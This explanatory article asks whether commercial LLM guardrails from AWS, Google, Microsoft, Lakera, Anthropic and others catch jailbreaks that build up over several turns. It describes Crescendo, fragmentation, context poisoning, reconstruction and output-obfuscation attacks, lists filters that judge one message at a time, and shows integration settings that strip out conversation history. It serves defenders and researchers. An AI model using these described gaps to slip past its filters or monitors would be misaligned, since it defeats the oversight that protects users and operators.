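# Do commercial AI guardrails catch attacks that build up over a conversation?

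## How guardrails work and what a gradual attack is

A guardrail is a set of filters that a company places around a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) to screen what users send and what the model answers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer guardrails through their cloud services. A business that adds an assistant to its product can switch one on and choose which filters to run, and how strictly, without changing the model. Guardrails are needed because some users try to extract material that the model's rules forbid, or to use the product in ways its developer never intended. Security researchers call an attempt to defeat a model's safety rules a jailbreak.

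The simplest jailbreaks use a single message. An attacker can also spread the attempt over a conversation, so that its purpose is clear only from several messages together. Researchers disagree about how well commercial guardrails catch these longer attacks. Some think that filters which judge one message at a time offer little protection against them, while others expect filters that read the whole conversation to close the gap. Another argument is that the attacker's persistence and the choice of model matter more than the gradual build-up.

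### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a customer types a question into a bank's assistant. Before the model receives the question, the bank's application sends it to an input filter, which checks the message and, in some products, part or all of the earlier conversation. If the message passes, the model writes a reply, and an output filter checks that reply before the customer reads it or while the text is still appearing. Some output filters check only the reply, while others check it together with the question.

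AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes what happens when a guardrail intervenes. If it blocks the user's input, the user gets a message that the developer wrote in advance, and Amazon charges for the guardrail's check but not for the model. If it blocks the model's answer, the user sees the same kind of message, but the developer also pays for the answer. The guardrail can also mask sensitive information in the answer and let the rest through.

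Products that let a model take actions, such as searching a database, need more checkpoints. Microsoft's Foundry service supports four: the user's input, the request the model is about to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview.

Detecting a violation and blocking it are separate steps. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes an "inspect only" mode for Google's filter, which logs a violation and lets the message continue, and an "inspect and block" mode, which stops it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields filter returns two true-or-false values, "detected" and "filtered", and a message can be detected without being filtered. In the basic arrangement in Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor*, the filter only returns its findings, and the bank's own software controls what happens next. An attack can therefore reach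 the model even when the filter detects it.

A guardrail's yes-or-no decision usually comes from comparing a score with a threshold. An example in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the guide to a small open detector, shows a score of 0.001 for a plain greeting and 1.000 for an explicit attempt to cancel the model's instructions. Most real messages are harder to classify than those two. Someone has to choose the threshold, so two companies can buy the same product and end up with quite different protection. Google offers three settings, from one that flags only near-certain violations to one that flags the slightest indication of a violation, and warns that the most sensitive setting can produce many false alarms.

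### The guardrail and the model's own refusals

An LLM can also decline a request without any filter, because developers train it to do so as part of a process called alignment. This training changes the model itself, whereas a guardrail is separate, so a company can adjust it without changing the model. The two look much alike to the customer, since both end in a polite refusal.

The difference matters when reading test results. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is part of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, and it finished the comparison before 10 March 2025. The researchers tried 123 single-message jailbreaks, and the platforms' output filters blocked two answers, one answer and none. In many cases the model had already refused, which left the output filter nothing to block. Refusals explain only part of the low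 count, though, because Unit 42 also found harmful answers that the output filters missed.

In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the exchange and the model still produces a harmful answer. Either the guardrail or the model can stop an attack, so a safe outcome does not by itself show which one did.

### Attack detectors and content classifiers

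Vendors tend to sell two kinds of filter under the name "guardrail". A harmful-content classifier looks for forbidden subject matter, however the request is worded. Microsoft sorts this content into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each at four severity levels, from safe to high. A prompt-attack detector looks for attempts to override the model's rules, on any subject. According to the model card for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the detector checks only for intent to supersede the developer's or user's instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful".

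AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example that shows the difference between a prompt-attack detector and a harmful-content classifier. A customer tells a banking assistant to disregard its earlier instructions, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The detector should flag this because the customer is trying to replace the developer's instructions, but the classifier should not, because the request is harmless. If a user instead asks outright for forbidden material without trying to override any rule, the classifier, not the detector, should flag the request.

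Developers can also leave a detector inactive by mistake. A developer's instructions to the model ("you are a banking assistant") look much like an attacker's attempt to rewrite them. So for some of its interfaces, AWS requires developers to tag the user's part of the text. Without the tags, the prompt-attack filter does not screen those requests.

An attack that builds up slowly can get past both filters. Its early messages may contain no forbidden subject matter, and if the user never tells the model to drop its rules, the conversation may never include anything that resembles an override. Meta says its detector focuses on "explicit, known attack patterns", and a series of small, reasonable-looking steps does not fit that description well.

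### Gradual and layered attacks

A gradual attack is spread over several turns, with earlier messages setting up later ones. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The best-known early case is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers discovered and the company described publicly in April 2024, after sharing the findings with other AI vendors. The attack usually needed fewer than ten turns. Microsoft's standard input filter failed against it because no individual message was a threat on its own, and keywords were not enough to reveal the harm. "Only when combined is the threat pattern clear," the company wrote. The model's own safeguards also had little to react to, since each request followed from something the model had just written and asked for only slightly more. Among other measures, Microsoft adapted its input filters to read the prior conversation.

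A later paper, *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), names five ways that risk can build up over a conversation. In fragmentation, each answer is acceptable but the answers together break a rule, so a filter that never combines them misses the violation. Aggregation leakage is the privacy version, where harmless facts about a person together identify them. In intent drift, the topic shifts in small steps, and in behavioral conditioning, the model gradually becomes less likely to refuse. The evidence for both is in the change between turns. In context poisoning, misleading material is planted early in the conversation, and the model later treats it as trustworthy. The paper presents the list as a starting point and does not establish that the types are mutually exclusive. Real conversations could plausibly show two or three at once.

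A layered attack combines several techniques, in one message or across turns, so the term overlaps with "gradual". When one message contains all the layers, the filter receives the complete attack, and a miss means it failed to recognise it. When the layers arrive over several turns, a miss could come from poor recognition, lack of memory, or both. Collections of attacks often mix these cases. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) summarises the MHJ dataset, which holds 537 multi-turn jailbreaks that people wrote by hand, sorted under seven tactics. At least two of these tactics, obfuscation and direct requests, do not depend on gradual preparation. A poor score on such a collection is therefore weak evidence that the filter failed for lack of memory.

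### Judging a message or judging a conversation

A per-message filter judges each message alone and keeps no memory of the conversation. Google's Model Armor is a clear commercial example: Google Cloud lists among its limitations that it inspects each prompt and response independently and does not track conversation history. A conversation-level filter gives a verdict that depends on earlier turns. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, who work at the security vendor Highflame, describe three ways to build one:

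- The filter can reread the whole transcript at every turn, which becomes slow and expensive as the conversation grows.
- It can reread only a sliding window of recent turns, which is cheaper but loses whatever has passed out of the window.
- It can keep a running state, a compact numerical record that it updates after each turn without going back to the old text.

A product's label does not always show whether a company's guardrail checks single messages or whole conversations. AWS lets developers submit only the user's latest input for evaluation, so a filter that could use the conversation history may never receive it. Researchers also have trouble separating the two kinds. Wang and colleagues' review lists Meta's Llama Guard, a harmful-content classifier, first as a filter that works on single prompts or responses and later as one that works on whole sessions.

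An invented five-turn conversation shows how memory can help a filter. The per-message filter gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1 and flags any message that scores 0.50 or higher. The conversation-level filter keeps a running total. At each turn, it adds the new message's score to 80 percent of the previous total, and it flags the conversation when the total reaches 0.80.

| Turn | Score of the message alone | Running total |
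|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The per-message filter passes all five messages, since the highest score is only 0.35, but the running total crosses its threshold at turn five. Mishra and colleagues define the general case in the same terms. In their definition, *g* scores a turn alone and has threshold *τ*, while *G* also uses the earlier turns and has threshold *θ*. A harmful conversation belongs to their class if the highest *g* stays below *τ* and the highest *G* is at least *θ*. The definition requires only that some suitable *G* exists, not that any commercial product contains it.

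Not every way of combining scores helps. The average of the five scores is 0.22, and an average can never exceed the highest score, so averaging could not have put this conversation over the 0.50 line. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that similarly concluded that averaging risk over turns is inherently insufficient.

A running total can also flag a harmless conversation on a sensitive subject. If a nurse asks about medicines and every message scores a mild 0.20, the total rises gradually and crosses 0.80 at turn eight, so the filter flags the conversation. A filter that rereads the text has a better chance of telling this conversation from an attack, because it can check whether the messages fit together into something harmful. A block can also come too late. If the filter blocks the fifth answer, the user already has the first four, which in a fragmentation attack may be most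 of what the attacker wanted.

### The basic measures

Four measures recur throughout the research. Recall is the share of real attacks that a filter flags. Precision is the share of a filter's flags that are real attacks. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages or conversations that a filter flags. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the whole system, guardrail and model together.

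Two of the platforms in Unit 42's comparison had nearly the same recall at the input, blocking 112 and 114 of the 123 attacks. But the first also blocked 6 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and the second blocked 131. Precision on that set of prompts was about 95 percent for the first and 47 percent for the second. Both figures would be lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are presumably much rarer.

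Recall can be an even worse guide to the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version of Meta's Prompt Guard on 600 queries from ActorAttack, a gradual attack, with the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind the filter. The filter let 99.5 percent of the queries through, yet the attack success rate was 22.5 percent. Without the filter, it was 22.7 percent, so nearly all the resistance came from the model.

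## The view that per-message filters leave gradual attacks uncovered

The case against per-message filters is that they lack information. Better training can make a filter better at recognising an attack in the text it receives, but training cannot supply evidence that appears only in earlier messages. The argument has three steps:

1. A per-message filter bases its verdict on the current message alone, so it works only if that message contains enough information to tell an attack from ordinary use.
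2. In a gradual attack, the attacker chooses messages that do not contain enough. A harmless user could plausibly have sent any one of them.
3. The filter must therefore treat the attacker's messages and the harmless user's messages alike. If it passes both, it misses the attack, and if it flags both, it raises false alarms.

Suppose 1,000 people send a support assistant the same follow-up question, and ten of them are partway through an attack. A per-message filter gives all 1,000 messages the same score. If the score is above the threshold, the filter catches the ten attackers but also interrupts 990 harmless users, so its precision is 1 percent. If the score is below the threshold, the filter misses all ten attackers, so its recall is zero. Moving the threshold only switches between these two results. Earlier messages in the ten attackers' conversations may look quite different from those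 in the others, but the filter doesn't receive them.

The argument does not require messages to be identical, which they rarely are. Let *A* be the distribution of messages that attackers send and *H* the distribution of messages that harmless users send. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that *A* and *H* give to the same set of messages. The messages a filter flags form one such set, so its recall minus its false-alarm rate, counted per message, cannot exceed that distance. If the distance is 0, the two rates are always equal. If it is 0.3, a filter that flags 1 percent of harmless messages can flag at most 31 percent of the attacker's. Better engineering cannot raise this limit as long as the filter receives one message at a time, and an attacker can lower it by imitating ordinary users.

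### Does the current message contain enough?

The first step holds for every per-message filter, but it is a problem only for some kinds of harm. A filter needs no context to judge a message that asks outright for forbidden material. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) gives an example where context is necessary. A caller tells an AI agent that a supervisor has already verified their identity, then asks for the full Social Security number on file. The request contains no slur, violent language or familiar jailbreak pattern. Only the call history shows that nobody verified anything. Luque Pérez works for Parloa, which sells a filter that reads the whole conversation, so the company has an interest in the example. The example is still fair, because the message alone can't show whether the claim is true.

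Missing context can also cause false alarms. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, a guide from a security vendor whose filter Check Point now sells, gives an example in which the filter checks an answer while it is still appearing. The filter flags "I like to kill" and clears it once the sentence continues with "time by playing video games". The missing context here is the rest of the sentence rather than an earlier turn, but in both cases the filter checks text without the context it needs.

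Defenders of per-message filters usually challenge the second step. They argue that the attacker must eventually ask for what they want, and that a filter reading only the last message can catch that request. Some gradual attacks do end with such a request. In others, such as Crescendo, the last message can ask for more of something identified only in earlier text, so the filter cannot tell what the attacker is requesting. Microsoft reported that Crescendo became significantly less effective when the company gave its existing detectors the earlier conversation, without improving the detectors themselves. It published no figure, but the result is what one would expect if the detectors had missed attacks because they lacked context, rather than because they were poor at recognizing harmful content.

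Mishra and colleagues define a class of conversations in which no single message reaches the filter's threshold. The reply that the filter will catch the last message fails for this class by definition, but an attack that ends with an explicit request falls outside it. The two sides can therefore agree on the logic and still disagree about how many real attacks belong to the class, a question that only tests can settle.

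The three steps also leave out that a long attack gives the filter many chances to flag it. Suppose a filter flags 10 percent of an attacker's messages and 1 percent of harmless ones, each independently of the others. Over ten turns, it would flag at least one message in about 65 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless conversations. A filter with no memory of earlier messages can therefore catch a larger share of attacks than of individual attack messages.

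Assuming that the checks are independent, though, overstates the chance of catching an attack. Messages in one conversation resemble each other, so a filter that misses the first is more likely to miss the next, and an attacker can reword a blocked message. False alarms also accumulate. Lakera says its customers typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent after calibration. If that rate applies to each check, a harmless ten-turn conversation would have up to a 5 percent chance of being interrupted.

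### Which error do companies choose?

At the third step, a company must choose between missed attacks and false alarms, and vendors tend to steer new customers toward settings that produce fewer false alarms. Google Cloud recommends Model Armor's "High" threshold, which flags only near-certain violations, for production systems where uninterrupted use is the priority. For attack detection, it advises customers to start at "High" or "Medium and above", and to choose "High" for applications like Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. It labels the most sensitive setting "Use with caution", but also calls it potentially suitable for detecting jailbreaks, where a missed attack can do more harm than a false alarm.

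Lakera gives similar advice. It describes its default policy as intentionally strict and likely to flag more than a live product should. For a staged rollout, it suggests that customers start blocking at the most lenient level and gradually raise the sensitivity.

This advice is reasonable for a business whose users are nearly all harmless. But the early messages of a gradual attack show at most slight signs of a violation, and the recommended starting settings let such messages through, so a company that follows the advice is in effect accepting that it will miss these attacks.

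### What vendors say their filters read

The argument applies in full only to products that judge one message at a time, and some vendors are clearer than others about which products do. *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, a guide to a beta feature from the data and AI software company Databricks, states the limit most plainly. The feature sends a language model the latest user message or the latest reply to evaluate, without earlier turns, the developer's instructions or the content of tool calls. The guide says the evaluator therefore "cannot detect patterns that span multiple messages", such as gradual escalation. It explains that short inputs keep the check fast and its size predictable.

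The same guide shows how a feature list can mislead a buyer. Databricks says the evaluator considers context so that it can tell a violation from fiction or news reporting, but the only context it receives is the rest of the same message. The jailbreak template also covers "payload splitting", in which an attacker divides a forbidden request into parts, but the evaluator could recognise the parts only if they all arrived in one message. By July 2026 Databricks offered "service policies" as well, which decide on each request "based on content and context", so this newer product may not have the same limitation.

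Google Cloud's Model Armor keeps no conversation history, and it also does not decode encoded text. It therefore cannot read an encoded message even when the whole message arrives at once, and keeping history would not change that. Privacy may be part of the reason it keeps no history. Model Armor processes text in memory and discards it after the analysis, unless the customer turns on logging. Privacy is a good reason not to store conversations, but the filter could still reread earlier turns if the application sent them again with every request.

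It is less clear whether Microsoft's filters cover gradual attacks. In 2024 Microsoft said it had extended its input filters to the prior conversation, and it updated the technology behind its own products, including the Copilot assistants. But according to its developer documentation, the filters for the four harm categories and the optional Prompt Shields apply by default to the latest user content in the standard chat interface. The documentation does not state whether earlier messages affect the result. Luque Pérez says that the Azure filters inside Parloa's product evaluate one message at a time. The filter that Microsoft sells to other companies therefore may not include the changes it made for Copilot.

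Microsoft's list of the user attacks that Prompt Shields covers also supports this view. It has four classes: attempts to change the system's rules, role-play, encoding, and fake conversations that the user writes into a single message. A filter could recognise any of these from one message. The list does not include gradual escalation, though Prompt Shields might still catch some gradual attacks.

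Some vendors defend checking only new text. Lakera's *Screening Agent Conversations* explains that the filter screens the last interaction because earlier ones "should already have been screened" when they occurred. This flags a threat while the application can still act on it and avoids repeating the alarm on every later turn. Pangea's *APIs*, the guide to CrowdStrike's AIDR filter, likewise assumes that the application has submitted every previous turn. AIDR keeps no context between calls and analyses only the messages since the model's last reply.

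This answers the worry that some messages escape inspection well, but it doesn't answer the argument from missing information, because five separate verdicts on five mild messages don't include a verdict on the five together. Lakera goes further than CrowdStrike because some of its detectors read earlier messages as context. It gives the example of a detector that checks whether the user's request justifies an action the model is about to take. Lakera does not state whether its prompt-attack detector also uses the history this way, and the guide gives no test results. *HTTP API*, from the monitoring software company Datadog, describes a similar arrangement in which the AI Guard filter evaluates the last message and uses the earlier ones as context, though it does not single out particular detectors.

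OpenAI makes the clearest claim to cover gradual attacks. Its *Jailbreak Detection* documents a check in its guardrails library that reads up to ten turns by default and looks for "multi-turn escalation patterns". Crescendo usually needs fewer than ten turns, so the default would normally cover the whole attack. A slower attack could exceed that limit, and a developer can set the limit to one turn, which makes the check a per-message filter.

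Amazon Bedrock can also receive the conversation. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says the guardrail checks all the messages in a request unless the developer marks particular parts for checking. It does not check tool results, so text that a tool returns can enter the conversation unchecked. AWS's *Concepts* describes a newer interface that accepts either a single message or a multi-turn sequence and returns scores without blocking anything. AWS does not state whether the filter in either case weighs the messages together or checks them one by one. A filter that checks them one by one could receive an entire gradual attack and still find no single message to flag.

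Cisco's documentation also does not explain how an earlier message affects the verdict on a later one. Cisco's *Getting Started* says that chat inspection examines "entire conversations or interactions", and *Inspect conversations* specifies a list of messages as the input. The result includes a safe-or-unsafe verdict and can name the rules that the conversation violated. Customers can choose among eleven rules, including one for prompt injection but none for escalation. *AI Defense Inspection API* says that the customer's application makes the final decision when it uses this interface.

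Palo Alto Networks groups messages into sessions, but apparently for people to read. Its *AI Sessions and API Application Views* describes a screen where security staff can follow one conversation's prompts and responses in order, provided the application attaches the same identifier to each call. Its *Prisma AIRS AI Runtime API* says that the application sends prompts or responses for scanning, but does not state whether the detectors use earlier ones. Lakera's *Get detailed detection results* says that Lakera also accepts a conversation identifier, but does not say that any detector uses it. An identifier lets a vendor connect the turns, which is useful in an investigation, but it is not evidence that the filter connects them before giving a verdict.

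Whether NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit catches gradual attacks depends largely on the customer, who writes the question that its self-check feature puts to a language model. The sample questions for user input in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* include only the current message, so a company that copies them gets a per-message filter. NVIDIA recommends the samples only as a starting point.

In the table, "not stated" means only that the vendor does not document whether the filter uses the conversation history. The dates matter because vendors revise these products often.

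| Product | What the filter reads | Who decides what happens | Documentation date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Each prompt or response alone; no history, no decoding | The customer chooses logging or blocking; the calling service enforces it | October 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry filters and Prompt Shields | Latest user content by default; use of history not stated | The developer chooses to annotate or block | June 2026 |
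| Databricks AI Gateway guardrails (beta) | Latest user message or reply; no earlier turns | The gateway blocks, rewrites or only logs, as the customer chose | May 2026 |
| CrowdStrike AIDR (Pangea) | New messages since the last reply, plus the developer's instructions | The application, or in some set-ups AIDR itself | November 2026 |
| Lakera Guard (Check Point AI Guardrails) | Last interaction; some detectors use earlier messages as context | The application | November 2026 |
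| Datadog AI Guard | Last message, with earlier messages as context | The application | November 2026 |
| AWS Bedrock, Converse interface | All messages, or only the parts the developer marks; joint judgement not stated | The service blocks or masks, as the developer configured | November 2026 |
| AWS Bedrock, checks interface | One message or a sequence; joint judgement not stated | The application | June 2026 |
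| OpenAI Guardrails, jailbreak check | Up to ten turns by default; adjustable to one | The developer sets the threshold; the application handles the alarm | January 2026 |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails, self-check | Current message in the sample input questions; use of history not stated | The customer's configuration | June 2026 |
| Cisco AI Defense | A list of messages; effect of earlier ones not stated | The application | July 2026 |
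| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Prompts or responses; use of history not stated | The customer's security profile sets the action | July 2026 |

### How an integration can remove the context

A filter that can read a whole conversation does so only if the application sends it. Cost is a common reason for sending less. If a conversation has 20 user messages of equal length, an application that submits all the user messages so far at each turn pays for 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 message checks, while one that submits only the newest message pays for 20.

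Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option called guardLatestUserMessage, which is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the toolkit finds the latest user message that contains text or an image and marks it for the Bedrock guardrail. According to the toolkit's *BedrockGuardrailConfig* documentation, this can improve performance and reduce costs in multi-turn conversations. The documentation lists no effect on detection.

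Once a request to Bedrock contains one marked passage, the guardrail generally skips all the unmarked text in the messages, though AWS describes a case in which a word filter still applies. One setting can therefore reduce what the filter receives from the whole conversation to a single message, without any change to the guardrail's own configuration. A developer can check for this by turning on Bedrock's tracing, which records how much text the guardrail covered. In AWS's example, a request for a heavy metal playlist, the guardrail covered 39 of 72 characters.

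Software between the application and the filter can have the same effect. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* explains how to connect Microsoft's filter to AISIX, a gateway that passes requests between applications and models. With one setting, AISIX removes any history that the model has already answered, then sends the remaining text to Microsoft. Cisco's interface accepts a list of messages, but the sample code in NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* sends only the current input or output text to Cisco's check.

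In other cases, the developer puts the check somewhere that doesn't receive the conversation history. Datadog describes an agent on Amazon Bedrock whose guardrail runs inside the function that carries out a tool call. That function receives the details of the current call but not the user's original request. The developer can inspect what the tool returns, but cannot check whether the call makes sense given the conversation so far.

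The history that reaches a guardrail can also be incomplete. NVIDIA says that when a NeMo prompt exceeds its maximum length, 16,000 characters by default, the toolkit removes the oldest turns first. Those are the turns that matter most in context poisoning. OpenAI advises developers to add messages to the history only after they pass the guardrails. This keeps blocked text away from the model, but a later check that reads the same history would miss the user's earlier blocked attempts.

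The clearest case of discarded context comes from Drupal, open-source software for building websites. In *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, the contributor abhisekmazumdar reported that two of Drupal's guardrail plugins received the full chat history but checked only the final message. One plugin searches for text patterns and the other keeps a chatbot to permitted topics. Unlike the Strands option, this was not the site owner's choice. In the report's example, a user's first message would normally trigger a guardrail, and the second is harmless on its own. The plugin checks only the second message and lets the conversation continue.

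That example is weaker than it looks, because the user's first message was the newest one when it was sent. A plugin that ran at every turn should have caught it then, as Lakera and CrowdStrike assume. The bug matters most when an earlier message was not checked when it was sent.

The report suggests either a new plugin that scans each user message individually or an option to scan them all. As of May 2026, the developers had not yet agreed on one. Scanning each message separately would find a forbidden request that an earlier check had missed, but it would do little against a gradual attack, because the plugin would still detect only messages that break the rules by themselves.

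## The view that screening the whole exchange closes the gap

The main reason to expect conversation-level filters to close the gap is that they can check the model's answers as well as the user's messages. An attacker can spread a request over messages that each look harmless, but gains nothing until the model produces the forbidden material in an answer. A filter that reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it can stop the attack there.

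The argument avoids the problem in the support-assistant example, where attackers and harmless users all sent the same question. If the attackers' conversations lead the model to write something harmful, the answers they receive differ from everyone else's, and an output filter can separate the two groups without guessing anyone's intent. Reading the earlier conversation as well cannot lower the best result a filter could achieve, because the filter can ignore everything except the newest message. A real filter, however, may not use the extra text well.

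Attackers can hide from the output filter by getting the model to disguise its answer, but the answer may then be much worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level. Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, normally answered 74.2 percent correctly. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, its score fell to 32.3 and 49 percent, where guessing would score about 25. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, are concerned by the difference between the two scores because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy less.

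### Microsoft's multi-turn prompt filter

Microsoft's 2024 result with Crescendo supports the idea that context helps. According to Microsoft, giving its existing detectors the prior conversation "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". Those detectors screen inputs, but each Crescendo request builds on the model's previous answers, so the earlier conversation contains much of the evidence an output filter would use.

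Microsoft gave no figure, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its wording would fit a fall in Crescendo's success rate from 90 percent to either 60 percent or 5 percent. The company also did not report how many harmless conversations the filter flagged, and it appears to have published neither figure since. Microsoft made the claim about its own products, and it does not seem to have released the multi-turn filter to outside developers.

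Those developers do get related protection. Microsoft described a second layer of defense against Crescendo, an "AI Watchdog", which is a detection system trained on adversarial examples. It is separate from the main model, so instructions aimed at that model should not influence it. Microsoft named Azure AI Content Safety, which it sells to developers, as an example of this approach. Developers can also use Prompt Shields. Microsoft does not list gradual escalation among the attacks Prompt Shields covers, but it has said that Prompt Shields detects and blocks a different multi-step attack in the models that Azure manages.

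A developer could also try Microsoft's experiment. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway that can send Microsoft's filter either the whole chat history or only the user's text. That filter may not be the detector Microsoft used against Crescendo, so the developer would have to test whether the extra history helps.

Two Microsoft researchers, Russinovich and Salem (2025), later wrote in *Crescendo* that they knew of no defences against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. This supports the argument for screening outputs, but it fits poorly with the company's earlier claim about an input filter. The researchers may have meant only published and tested defences.

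### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published much more detailed results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed two harmful-content classifiers around Claude, one for inputs and one for outputs. To train the classifiers, they wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. A language model then generated examples that fit the rules, and these were translated, paraphrased or combined with known jailbreak techniques. The training data also included automatically generated multi-turn attacks.

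After each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. It reads the answer without the user's question, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible on its own.

Anthropic then offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, based on usage logs. Some escalated gradually over several turns, and others split a harmful task into parts that looked innocent. Nobody submitted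 a method that answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

The prototype that the bounty hunters attacked, however, refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any company to sell. Sharma and colleagues also built a practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, it blocked more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the model alone. The bounty hunters had not attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of testing apply only to the prototype.

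The prize was also for a universal jailbreak, while someone running a gradual attack may want only one answer. A filter can pass the universal test and still let that answer through. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest of the ten questions, and four included one to the hardest, counting only answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

### Judging the answer with its conversation

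Anthropic later found two weaknesses in the design. In a reconstruction attack, the request reaches the input classifier in pieces scattered through harmless text, and the model puts them together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model answers in innocuous-sounding words whose real meaning depends on the user's message, so a classifier that reads only the answer can miss the harm.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the user's prompt and then the answer, in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time along with the earlier conversation. The researchers used an ordinary input classifier and gave it the answers too, with no special training, much as Microsoft had passed more text to its existing detectors.

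Testers attacked both designs with eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, so the rate fell by about half. But at the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have produced only about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The exchange classifier also checked answers with a larger model than the older design did, so the extra context may not explain the whole improvement.

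Reading everything with a larger model increased the filter's compute use by 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues reduced it by first screening every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute, then sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it sends exchanges for a second check instead of refusing them.

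In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while it writes. The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's, weighted 55 to 45. The table compares the four designs.

| Design | Computing cost of the filter, first design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real queries refused |
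|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Each of the probe's training examples has one label for the whole exchange, even if the harm appears only near the end. This creates a problem that also matters for gradual attacks. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent estimate of harm throughout the shared text.

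To solve this, the researchers gave more weight to the positions where the probe's score for harm is highest. Let *z* be the probe's score at one position, averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd token has little effect. The weight of that position is exp(*z*/*τ*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions, where *τ* controls how strongly the weight concentrates. With *τ* = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, the weights are about 0.7, 0.7 and 98.7 percent. The probe can therefore learn to give a mild opening a low score and still give a high score when the exchange turns harmful.

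Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got answers to all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic and Cunningham et al. acknowledge that testers did find universal jailbreaks for the first system and for the two-stage version of its successor.

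The 0.05 percent refusal rate comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Anthropic's announcement describes it as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so mistaken refusals made up at most 0.05 percent of queries. At that rate, a harmless ten-turn conversation would have at most about a 0.5 percent chance of being interrupted, compared with up to 5 percent at the rate Lakera reports for its customers.

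In the 2026 comparison, the design with separate classifiers refused only 0.073 percent of real queries, so most of the fall from 0.38 to 0.05 percent must come from changes other than reading in context. The final version would also need little extra computing, about 1 percent if Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

Most companies that buy guardrails could not get the same results by copying the design. The published tests cover only CBRN weapons, which ordinary customers rarely discuss. A filter for harassment or self-harm would process many more borderline conversations and presumably raise more false alarms. The system also protects Anthropic's own models, so its probe can use their internal calculations. A separate vendor would not normally have that access for a closed model like Claude. It could build the two-stage version without a probe, at about eight times the cost of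 the final system.

The results are also only indirect evidence about gradual attacks. The failure counts combine every technique the testers tried, and an attacker can use reconstruction or obfuscation in a single message. The results show that a filter that checks the question and answer together can be hard to defeat, but they don't measure recall on attacks that build up over ten turns.

### When no single answer is harmful

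The argument for output filtering depends on the harmful material appearing in a single answer. In a fragmentation attack, no single answer contains it, so an output filter that checks answers one at a time can miss the attack, just as an input filter that checks messages one at a time can.

A filter that rereads the whole exchange can flag the answer that completes the harmful combination, because the earlier answers are in the text it receives. Blocking only that last answer is still useful if the task fails without it, but much less so if the user can guess the rest.

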